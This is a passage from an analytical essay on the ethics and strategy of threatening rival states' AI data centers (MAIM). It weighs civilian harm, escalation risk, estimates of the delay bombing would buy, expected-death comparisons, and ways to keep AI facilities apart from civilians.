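| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
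| 3 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The two-year delay leads to 400,000 deaths, or 200,000 for each year of delay. Slower adoption would spread these deaths over more years, but the total would be the same as long as everything happens exactly two years late.

But the project was far from certain to produce the treatment. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of doing so, and there was an even chance that another laboratory would have found the treatment just as soon. The expected loss is then 400,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 20,000 lives.

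In the desert example, the project had a 10 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and destroying the building halved that danger. The strike therefore saved 5 million lives on average, 250 times the number of deaths expected from the delay. If the chance of disaster were below 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500, the delay would kill more people than the strike saved, even if the strike itself hurt nobody.

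The example shows that a strike on an empty building could lead to many deaths, and that this loss matters most when the danger is small or doubtful. It can't show that AI will find such a treatment, since I could have chosen almost any probabilities. It leaves out harmful inventions, such as new biological weapons, that the strike might also delay.

If a strike on an AI facility delays a treatment and 20,000 people die as a result, it doesn't follow that the strike is as bad as killing 20,000 people. A parliament that cuts its medical research budget might cause as many deaths, and few people would call that murder. The strike is worse than a budget cut because it stops other people's work. But the attacker doesn't aim at the patients, and nobody, including the patients, can ever know who would have lived.

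Lost growth usually matters less than lost treatments. A country that grows by 2 percent a year and loses two years of growth will be about 4 percent poorer than it would have been. If it is rich, its people will only have to wait two years longer for the income they expected. In a poor country, the missing money might have paid for clinics. AI might make economies grow much faster than 2 percent, which would make any delay more expensive.

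Some philosophers give future benefits enormous weight. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a vast number of possible lives are lost every second that humanity delays spreading into space. He still concluded, on utilitarian grounds, that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So even people who care most about the distant future have little reason to oppose a delay that makes extinction less likely.

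### Are people who depend on AI hostages?

People can be held hostage without being threatened with death. If a rival threatened to shut down a country's AI services until angry patients and unpaid workers made their government give up a project, it would be holding their livelihoods hostage. The threat would lose its force if everyone had a good backup, so it relies on harm to civilians, as broad sanctions do in Gordon's account.

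A rival that only wants to stop a training run doesn't need anyone to suffer. It would lose nothing if medical researchers using the same data center moved their work elsewhere beforehand. If an attack delays a cure, the harm to patients is a side effect, and the rival has to show that stopping the project is worth that harm.

The case is less clear when a government is building superintelligence mainly to make its people rich. A threat to destroy the project works by denying them that wealth, so in a sense it relies on the public losing something. But the public would lose only what the forbidden project would have brought. Police who stop a bank robbery also deprive the robber's children of money, but they aren't holding the children hostage. The threat becomes hostage-taking when it extends to things people would have had without the project, such as their savings or existing jobs.

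Someone might reply that threatening wealth is acceptable even then, because lost wealth, unlike lost life, can be replaced. This is a strong reason to prefer economic threats to McNamara's. An attacker that turns out to be wrong can compensate a worker for a year's lost wages, although governments that bomb other countries rarely do.

The reply fails for people who die because of the loss. A child who dies because sanctions emptied a clinic, or a patient who dies waiting for a delayed cure, is lost as permanently as someone killed by a bomb. The reply also assumes that someone stops the harm in time. Christiansen and Powers thought sanctions left more room than war to limit the damage, because the damage builds up slowly. Rodríguez and colleagues' results partly support them. They found that economic sanctions raised infant deaths by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than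 10 percent from the seventh year on. A government can lift sanctions in a day, but replacing a bombed data center may take years. If the aim is only to stop a dangerous project, it would be better to disable the chips reversibly.

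## Do threats against AI facilities still rest on threats against populations?

The upper steps of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder are meant for a government that would rather switch off a rival's chips than bomb them, but finds that switching them off doesn't work. Missile strikes on data centers rank above cyberattacks. The top step, which MIRI calls "broader hostilities," includes large attacks on many data centers and threats to assets unrelated to AI, which could include a naval base, a port or a city's power supply.

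Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM adds to MAD without replacing it. Governments would keep their nuclear missiles while also threatening each other's data centers. A family in Chicago or Shanghai would be just as exposed to nuclear attack as before, unless the new threats made a war less likely.

According to an automated summary, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington suggested missile strikes on the data centers to keep China from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Critics called the idea reckless. The proposal probably comes from *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026) featured that week. Automated summaries often drop qualifications, so the proposal may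 be more cautious than it sounds.

### What would stop the victim from hitting back?

Suppose China destroys a data center in Virginia with conventional missiles. The United States loses the building, and perhaps a few night staff are killed, but it still has all its armed forces. It could bomb a Chinese data center or the base that launched the missiles, or it could retaliate on a much larger scale. China's leaders would be foolish to fire unless they had some reason to think the United States would not go as far as ruining China.

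If China attacked an American data center and the United States destroyed only a Chinese one in return, China might consider the exchange a good one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for a queen, since the country that is behind in AI has less to lose. He concludes that a government relying on punishment to protect its AI industry would have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry. China would then need a bigger threat of its own to deter that reprisal, and the escalation could continue up to nuclear weapons, the biggest threat either country has.

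Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States' 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They doubt that China would risk such a response to stop an AI project, and they think a missile strike would be even riskier than a cyberattack. They also describe an alternative American strategy of promising massive retaliation for any attack on AI facilities while hiding and hardening them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

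Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can deter, and they point out that American generals have given similar warnings about destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If those warnings work, a threat against foreign cities may help protect the American power grid from hackers.

The American bishops would have objected to this, since they accepted nuclear weapons only as a deterrent to other nuclear weapons. A nuclear reply to a cyberattack is plainly outside that limit. So is keeping nuclear weapons for protection while bombing another country's laboratories, at least if the weapons are meant to deter conventional reprisals.

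A government could threaten something milder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties if someone attacks its AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version deliberately less specific. A rival reading a vague warning from a nuclear power may still fear nuclear retaliation, much as Ramsey thought missiles deter simply by existing.

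MAIM itself doesn't depend on retaliation, since destroyed chips stop computing whether or not anyone fears a nuclear war. But the attacking country could still face retaliation, possibly nuclear, and its leaders will weigh that risk before ordering the attack.

How far MAIM relies on hostage populations therefore depends on who is making the threat. Suppose every civilian in both countries were safe from attack. The United States could still threaten a laboratory in China, since it has long-range conventional forces and could probably withstand a conventional reply. China has much less ability to strike the American mainland. It could hit American bases and ships in Asia, but it would lose its most frightening means of keeping the war small, so its threat to a data center in Virginia would be weaker.

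### A threat that leaves something to chance

It may seem strange that a nuclear arsenal could protect a country that has just bombed a data center, because neither government would deliberately start a war that would destroy its own country over a building, and both know this.

Schelling dealt with this problem in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government can't easily persuade anyone that it will choose to destroy itself, but it can more easily persuade them that it will risk a catastrophe nobody chooses. He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where nobody can be sure which step will make them fall. Someone who would never jump off a cliff may still walk some way down a slope, and if he is roped to another person, that person has a reason to give in before they both fall.

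A missile strike on a data center would be a step down that slope. The victim may mistake it for the start of a larger attack. A commander may fire at an approaching aircraft without waiting for orders, or a strike on the airfield that launched the raid may also destroy bombers that carry nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks some attacks are certainly too small to bring a nuclear response, but that nobody, including the government that would have to respond, is likely to know the exact limit in advance.

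In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says that nuclear weapons turn a serious conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. Supporters of MAIM expect governments to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. If they do, they could accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

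A government that threatens AI facilities can treat the risk to civilians as a side effect or as a source of pressure. One government might do all it can to prevent escalation, for instance by keeping nuclear forces out of the operation and telling the other side that no further attack is coming. Barnett and Scher ask whether a government could demonstrate that its strikes would hit data centers and not population centers. For a government that tried this, a nuclear war would be a terrible side effect. Another government might want its rival to fear losing control of events and therefore give way. That government is using the danger to civilians to get what it wants, even though it hopes that none of them will die.

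The country that owns the data center may also want rivals to think an attack on it is likely to escalate. Mueller lists putting facilities that a rival might attack near civilian populations as one of several ways to make a limited threat of retaliation more believable. This would make the people living nearby hostages of their own government, and it is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

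Fearon doubts that any of this is necessary because, he argues, AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike would need many thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. Even a very good missile defense might not stop a country from smuggling bombs into its rival's cities ahead of time. If AI produces new ways to harm foreign populations, he thinks they will merely add to "the condition of mutual hostages that already exists."

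If Fearon is right, a government that is losing the AI race already has reason to feel fairly safe, and much less reason to bomb a rival's laboratory. If he is wrong, and superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to strike while the deterrent still works. MAIM would then preserve MAD by protecting each country's ability to destroy the other's cities, even though MAIM's own threat was supposed to leave cities out of it. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, however, and a country's nuclear weapons are little use against an AI that nobody controls.

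### How much time would bombing buy?

The case for a limited threat is weaker if a few strikes would accomplish little. A computer model published in 2026 by a researcher Delaney had mentored gives the most detailed estimate so far of how long attacks on computing capacity would delay superintelligence.

The model works in four steps:

1. It sets a target for the "effective compute" needed to build a dangerous system. This is the amount of calculation, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method does the same job with half the calculation, it doubles the effective compute of the same chips.
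2. It projects how much computing capacity the United States and China will have and how they will divide it among large sites. It gives China about 9 percent of the world's total by the time of an attack.
3. It estimates how fast algorithms will improve, which depends partly on how much computing power researchers have for experiments.
4. It removes some of the capacity and compares the new date for reaching the target with the old one.

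The model has three scenarios. In the minimal one, an attacker hits either the largest data centers or the factories that make and package advanced chips. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's present capacity makes little difference, because so many new chips arrive each year that they soon outnumber the lost ones. Hitting the factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because there are few of them and destroying them could remove more than 90 percent of future supply for years. But this works best early on, since most of the chips the project needs are installed later. The earlier an attacker strikes, the less evidence there is that the AI is dangerous, a difficulty Israel also faced at Osirak.

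The medium scenario combines the two kinds of target. The longest possible delay is not much greater, but an attack remains useful for longer. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing capacity and then keeps destroying 90 percent of whatever the victim adds each month. This slows the project much more, but it is a continuing bombing campaign that would make peace talks much harder.

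The model's estimated delay is roughly one to five years, and at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Even that would take strikes on several dozen targets in the rival's homeland and its chip supply chain, and a single target might contain several buildings that need separate hits. Some of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so an attacker could easily bomb a third country too.

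The victim can also recover some of the loss by pooling the chips that survive. In the model, the victim's government takes 90 percent of the remaining capacity and gives it to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research and stops serving customers. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After some attacks on the supply chain alone, the leading company ends up with more computing power for research than it would have had in peacetime. The model's author calls this "involuntary industrial policy." A Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI might therefore lead Washington to speed it up.

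These results depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress that could be badly wrong. The model also assumes that the victim keeps building at its original pace, although private investors might not want to pay for data centers under repeated attack. If they stopped and the government didn't take over, the delay would be longer. But the model also assumes that the attacker destroys every target, and a real attacker would miss some, which would shorten the delay. The estimate of one to five years is too uncertain for planning a war, but it is a good reason to doubt that one raid would be enough.

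The desert data center looks like an unusually favorable case for the attacker, because destroying one empty building halved the danger. If a rival has to destroy dozens of sites across a nuclear-armed country, the risk of a wider war is much higher, and people will be at work at some of the sites.

The model's author infers that a government trying to hold back superintelligence indefinitely would have to either threaten targets other than computing capacity, which would take it toward the top of the escalation ladder, or make the milder steps, such as cyberattacks and economic sanctions, strong enough to deter by themselves. Nobody knows whether the milder steps would be enough. If they weren't, the government would be tempted to threaten things its rival valued more than chips, such as the rival's people and their livelihoods.

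### If cyberattacks stop working

The milder steps may also become harder to take. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that important AI projects will probably become much more secure. Their owners could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software, and better surveillance could make it harder for spies and saboteurs to get in. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage both failed, a rival that wanted to stop a project could threaten only missile strikes.

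Some people think a standoff in which governments threaten each other's AI facilities would be dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly believe that its rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival had started hiding its work. It might then fire missiles at the site and risk a nuclear war.

Barnett and Scher also worry that a saboteur might eventually run out of methods, because using one usually reveals something about it, and the victim then fixes the weakness it exploited. A government could save its best cyberattack for an emergency, but then it couldn't use small attacks to show that it was serious.

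Defenders are far from certain to win this contest, since AI also helps attackers find flaws. Fearon thinks that if both sides had equally good AI, the net effect would be unclear. But the problem can arise even if cyberattacks remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. A rival that could cause only minor disruption at a laboratory would face much the same choice as one that couldn't get into its systems at all.

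Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. If a rival would launch a missile when it couldn't succeed with a cyberattack, imperfect computer security could make a project safer for the people who live near it. This would probably be hard for a government to explain to its voters, or for a company to explain to its shareholders.

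### Comparing the expected deaths

Invented numbers can help compare a threat against cities with a threat against AI facilities. Suppose a country that threatens its rival's cities has a 0.1 percent chance each year of carrying out the threat, and that doing so would kill 100 million people. The expected death toll is 100,000 a year.

Now suppose a country threatens AI facilities instead. It is much more likely to carry out this threat, so assume a 10 percent chance each year. Assume also that a strike would kill 1,000 people, including night staff and people killed by stray missiles or a local power failure. The expected toll is then 100 deaths a year, a thousandth of the expected toll from threatening cities.

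But suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a strike leads to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people.

| What happens | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation against cities | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| A strike on an AI facility | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| A nuclear war that grows out of the strike | 10% × 1% = 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |

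The facility threat now causes 100,100 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the city threat. Even if the violence is usually small, a government that makes a threat a hundred times more likely to lead to violence can remain at least as dangerous to its neighbors as before.

Nearly all of those deaths come from the small chance of escalation. Making sure that every building was empty would save at most 100 expected lives a year, while cutting the chance of escalation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would save 90,000. Choosing a remote target and striking at night are still worthwhile, but a hotline between the two capitals might save many more people.

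Nobody knows the real chance of escalation. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. The next month Ukraine used drones to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack on a nuclear power's territory therefore need not end in nuclear war, but two cases can't show that the risk is below 1 percent, because even twenty attacks that each carried a 1 percent risk would usually pass without one. A campaign against dozens of sites in the United States or China could be more dangerous than either case. If it had a 5 percent chance of escalating, the expected deaths in the example would rise to about 500,000 a year.

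Even if the two threats could lead to the same number of deaths, they aren't morally equal. A government that burns a city in retaliation kills the city's people on purpose, while one that destroys a data center may be horrified by the deaths that follow. Kenny would see a great difference between the threats. McMahan would see a smaller one, because he thought the main wrong in deterrence was the risk of mass killing it imposed on people, and that risk is the same here. But his principle was about the risk of doing wrong oneself, and the country whose data center was attacked might be the first to use nuclear weapons. The attacker would then bear less of the blame for the war, but it would have attacked despite being warned that war could follow.

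### Would a race without agreed steps be worse?

MAIM leaves the nuclear threat in place, although the table treats the two threats as alternatives. On these numbers, a world with both would have 200,100 expected deaths a year. That would be a decisive objection to MAIM if the nuclear risk stayed at 0.1 percent without it, but MAIM's defenders don't think it would.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. A government that can't see what its rival is building will fear the worst, whether or not anyone has published an escalation ladder. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, agreed steps and regular talks would give a frightened government other actions to take before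 it launched missiles, and would help the other side understand what it meant.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also describes the race as dangerous, warning that it would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. That could happen even if neither side had ever threatened a data center.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason to expect less restraint in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a surprise attack that would disarm its enemy. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds, G the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the resources needed to prepare it. The attack is worthwhile only if G is greater than (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ p. If p is 50 percent, I is 10 and D is 1,000, G must exceed 1,020. Doubling D raises that threshold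 to 2,020. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages attack, and a country that waits is fairly safe.

In the AI race, by contrast, the paper assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else so completely that nobody can retaliate. The term for retaliation therefore drops out, and waiting makes a country no safer. MAIM is an attempt to restore a penalty for racing. But if the penalty is only the loss of some chips and a few years' delay, a government that expects to dominate the world may decide to accept it. A risk of nuclear war would be a much larger penalty, but it would also make civilian populations hostages again.

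Whether MAIM is worth its dangers depends on how dangerous the race would be without it. Suppose a race with no agreed steps carried a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. That would mean 300,000 expected deaths a year, about 100,000 more than under MAIM. If the chance were only 0.15 percent, there would be 150,000 expected deaths a year, about 50,000 fewer than under MAIM. If MAIM also made it less likely that someone would lose control of a superintelligence, that could matter more than either difference.

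Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that they can't determine whether a race or a deterrence regime has the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They add that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. A leader who had never accepted that an AI project could justify an attack would see a missile strike as plain aggression and might respond accordingly. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's call for talks, but it also means the years before everyone understood the rules could be the most dangerous.

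Governments could also avoid both threats and an unrestrained race. They could promise each other not to attack, as Mazarr proposed, or make agreements with inspections, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be much less likely to cause a war than either racing or threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections too, but they see MAIM as a way to get through the years until governments can verify what the others are doing. They doubt that wary rivals would accept limits nobody could enforce.

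If MAIM is only meant to last some years, it matters less that bombing can't stop superintelligence forever. But according to the 2026 modeling paper, time gained by bombing would be worth much less than time gained by agreement. A country that had just lost dozens of data centers would probably move its research into hardened military sites and hurry to build AI that could defeat its attacker. It would not want to let the attacker's inspectors in.

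## Can AI facilities be kept apart from civilians?

The owner of a data center usually has more control than any attacker over who would suffer if a missile hit it, because the owner chooses the site, the customers and the power supply, often years in advance. A threat against AI facilities could therefore hold almost nobody hostage, but only if the threatened country helps, and it may have reasons not to.

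### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centers away from cities. This would protect city residents from fires and from missiles that miss, but it would not protect distant customers who depend on the servers. A hospital in Chicago would still lose its records if an attack destroyed the desert data center that stored them.

Distance slows an AI service very little. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a site 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to each exchange. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, and a training run has no customers waiting. The larger drawback of a remote site is the expense of new power lines, roads, and housing for workers.

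Companies are building AI facilities both near people and far from them. Cheap land has drawn some of the largest projects to the countryside, such as Meta's data center on farmland in northeastern Louisiana. But xAI put its first giant data center in an old factory in Memphis, and northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centers is in the suburbs of Washington.

A government may also worry that a remote site is a more tempting target. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of attacking a data center beside a town, and the attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths. If the data center were moved to the desert, the rival might be five times as likely to attack it, but the attack would kill only 20 people, so the expected toll would be 1 death. The move would put the building at greater risk but make the townspeople much safer, at least if it didn't also raise the risk of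 a wider war.

### The duty to separate

The law puts some of the burden on the defender. "Passive precautions" are steps a country takes to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. ICRC commentary on the 1977 protocol lists three duties, each of which applies "to the maximum extent feasible":

- Try to move civilians and their property away from military objectives.
- Avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas.
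- Take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters and training civil defense services.

Governments should think about the second duty in peacetime, since an army can't easily move a headquarters or a data center once a war starts.

Just Security describes three ways to apply passive precautions to data centers. The strictest is for an army to stay out of buildings that serve civilians. South Korea's military has its own Defense Integrated Data Center, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian data and services were unaffected. The attack is weak evidence that separation protects civilians, because the hackers reportedly stole war plans, and a theft of documents would probably not have interrupted civilian services in a shared building either. South Korea's arrangement would help in a missile strike, which would interrupt civilian services in a shared building.

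An army that needs a commercial provider can at least keep its classified work in separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon, which can be shipped to places with little infrastructure. If separate buildings aren't feasible, the army can avoid sharing a site with health or banking records. An attack might then destroy a video game company's servers, which would hurt the company financially but would be unlikely to kill anyone.

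Separate buildings may still share cables and networks. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care against the computer*, argue that the duty to keep military objectives out of crowded areas could also cover crowded computer networks. They think completely separate networks would be the simplest solution, but the internet is too interconnected to allow this everywhere. They also suggest "digital markings" that would let malicious code recognize a protected system, much as a red cross on a roof identifies a hospital to a pilot. Stuxnet showed that code can check what system it is on before doing damage. But an army could put a hospital's marking on its own servers, and digital markings would not protect a facility from a missile.

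The ICRC asked governments in July 2026 to separate military from civilian computing, physically or technically, as far as feasible. The main drawback is that armies would lose some of the flexibility and power of the commercial cloud. Israel argues that the big technology companies give it capabilities that state-owned data centers alone could not.

This objection may become less persuasive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running AI in national security and emergency response, with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology. They are meant to stop foreign governments from stealing or tampering with models, but an army that moved its AI into such buildings would also have less reason to share servers with a hospital.

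Other plans would bring AI facilities and civilians closer together. In late 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centers. If one of these data centers served hospitals, the hospitals' records would be stored on a military base.

### Separating training from everyday services

Since MAIM mainly targets training, an attack would interrupt fewer everyday services if companies trained new models in buildings that did nothing else.

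Reserving chips for customers is difficult because demand for AI services rises and falls during the day. Suppose customers need 80,000 chips at the busiest hour but only 30,000 at night. If a company reserves 80,000 chips for them, 50,000 sit idle at night when they could be training the next model. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2025 that it moved chips from customer service to research and training when demand fell at night. Companies have a strong financial reason to do this, so a rival can't expect them to leave billions of dollars of equipment idle for its sake.

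Training is also spreading across several sites. In November 2025, Microsoft described linking its new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could train the same model. A rival trying to stop such a project might have to attack data centers near two cities or cut the cables linking them, which other people may also use.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centers become more valuable targets as federal agencies and infrastructure operators start to rely on AI, including for emergency management. An attack on a shared site could then disrupt the emergency response to that attack.

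### Power and inspections

Developers are already building on-site power plants for AI facilities. If a plant supplies only the facility, it can be attacked without causing a blackout in the surrounding area. But a plant costs money and can pollute the neighbors' air every day, which people in Memphis say xAI's gas turbines do. On-site power therefore makes more sense in the desert than in a city.

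Inspections could spare some data centers from attack. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers and is training dangerous systems in two of them. A rival that doesn't know which two could attack ten at random, but it would have only about a 24 percent chance (10/20 × 9/19) of hitting both. To be certain of hitting both, it would have to destroy all 20. If inspectors had identified the two, the rival could leave alone the 18 that posed no danger.

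A government that lets inspectors in also reveals to its rival where its facilities are, and perhaps some of its trade secrets. Knowing where to aim makes an attack easier and so possibly more likely. But the rival can also learn from inspections that there is nothing worth attacking.

The technology for this is still immature. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI chips are doing, with test sites, prizes, and eventually a "fully verifiable data center." It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring computing without the other side's help, which would be useful if a rival refused inspections. But a government can't easily show the public secret evidence that bombing a building is justified.

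### Who is to blame if an army shares a hospital's servers?

Suppose an army runs targeting software in a building that also stores patient records. An enemy missile destroys the building, and a patient dies after her doctors, unable to check her records, give her a drug she is allergic to. The army put her in danger by running the software there, even though the enemy fired the missile.

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since Israel's 2008–2009 war in Gaza, where Hamas fought from among civilians. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, had helped develop a military ethics for fighting terrorists. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they place responsibility for harm to the civilians "first and foremost" on the terrorists, who create the danger by disguising themselves as civilians and operating near them. They object to saying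 that Israeli soldiers impose the danger.

Avishai Margalit, another Israeli philosopher, and Walzer took the opposite side. As *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) recounts, they asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border. Israeli soldiers trying to retake it would accept extra danger to avoid killing the Israelis inside. Margalit and Walzer thought the soldiers should accept the same danger if the civilians were foreigners.

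Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls, whether or not they are citizens. Elsewhere, they said, it must try to limit the harm to civilians, for instance by warning them, but need not endanger its soldiers to do so. They noted that Israel had warned people in Gaza with leaflets and more than 150,000 phone calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people can't leave because they are old or sick, or are looking after someone who is. They also argued that although an army never controls the territory it is attacking, its soldiers always control the risks they impose.

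Kasher and Yadlin are right that an army that hides behind civilians deserves much of the blame. Their principle is awkward for Israel, which relies on commercial clouds. If an enemy bombed a building that held both the Israeli army's data and hospital records, Israel would seem to share responsibility for harm to the patients. Kasher and Yadlin could reply that the army chose the building for its computing power and wasn't hiding. That would make Israel less guilty than Hamas, but a government that carelessly endangers patients is still partly to blame for what happens to them.

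However, blaming the army doesn't excuse the attacker. If a nightclub owner locks the fire exits and an arsonist burns the place down, the owner's guilt doesn't reduce the arsonist's. Crooked Timber's *There ain’t no “just war”, there’s just war* explains that the law still requires an attacker to count human shields when weighing the harm, even though the other side broke the rules by using them. According to the ICRC commentary, the defender's duties are weaker than the attacker's.

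The argument about Gaza was largely about how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Someone who launches a missile at a data center from a thousand kilometers away is in little danger, so sparing civilians mostly means giving up time and surprise. A warning also works better than it did in Gaza, since a hospital can copy its records to another city much more easily than a sick person can flee. A warning may defeat the purpose of an attack on an army's data, because the army can copy that too. But the owner of a building full of chips that are training a dangerous model can't move them all in a few days, so a government that wants only to stop the training has little excuse for not giving notice.

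Kasher and Yadlin were also arguing in defense of soldiers who were protecting people from attacks already under way. They say the acceptable risk to bystanders depends on whether an action is meant for immediate defense or deterrence. A strike on an unfinished AI system is hard to call immediate defense, so even their view gives it only limited support.

### Doing without the threat

Mazarr would give up threats of sabotage altogether. He thinks they accomplish little anyway, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence first could block such an attack. He calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium."

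The United States would exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI programs, and it would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. It would gather more intelligence on foreign AI projects, including signs of accidents and misuse, and keep investing so it never fell far behind. Most importantly, it would make its society harder to hurt by protecting critical infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, and practicing how to keep services going when some systems fail. These preparations would help people such as hospital patients whether servers failed because of a missile strike, a crime or a flood.

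RAND's "rideout" strategy is similar. Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster and leave future leaders with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

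Making AI systems resilient to attack can conflict with keeping them away from civilians. Mazarr's methods for resilience include hiding and dispersing AI systems. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also recommends spreading data centers out, so that a single attack is less likely to interrupt a service, as an attack did in the Emirates. But a government that hides its most dangerous training among hundreds of ordinary data centers gives a rival more places to suspect and puts more people near a possible target. MAIM works best with a few large, isolated and visible sites, but these are also the easiest to destroy.

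Mazarr's plan also leaves some threats in place. He wants each country to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools," so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack. This is less provocative than threatening to strike first, since a government can avoid retaliation by not attacking. But the people living under that government can't make that choice for it, so it matters whether the retaliation would fall on them.

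The most common objection to restraint is that nobody would enforce it. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A promise not to attack is easy to keep while neither side wants to attack, but a government may break it if it thinks its rival is months away from dominating the world. Mazarr answers that a country has less reason to panic if it is hard to hurt and not far behind. His answer is good if progress is as gradual as he expects, but much weaker if an intelligence recursion can turn a small lead into a decisive one, as Hendrycks and Khoja think.

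It is weaker still against the fear that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence, because a promise not to interfere would protect the most reckless project along with the careful ones, and a country can't recover from extinction. Root (2026) uses game theory to model the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and suggests that shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. Governments would have to believe in those dangers first, and they would probably still want inspections and some penalty for cheating. The penalty could start with cutting off chips or trade, but a government that expected to have superintelligence within months might decide that it could withstand that.
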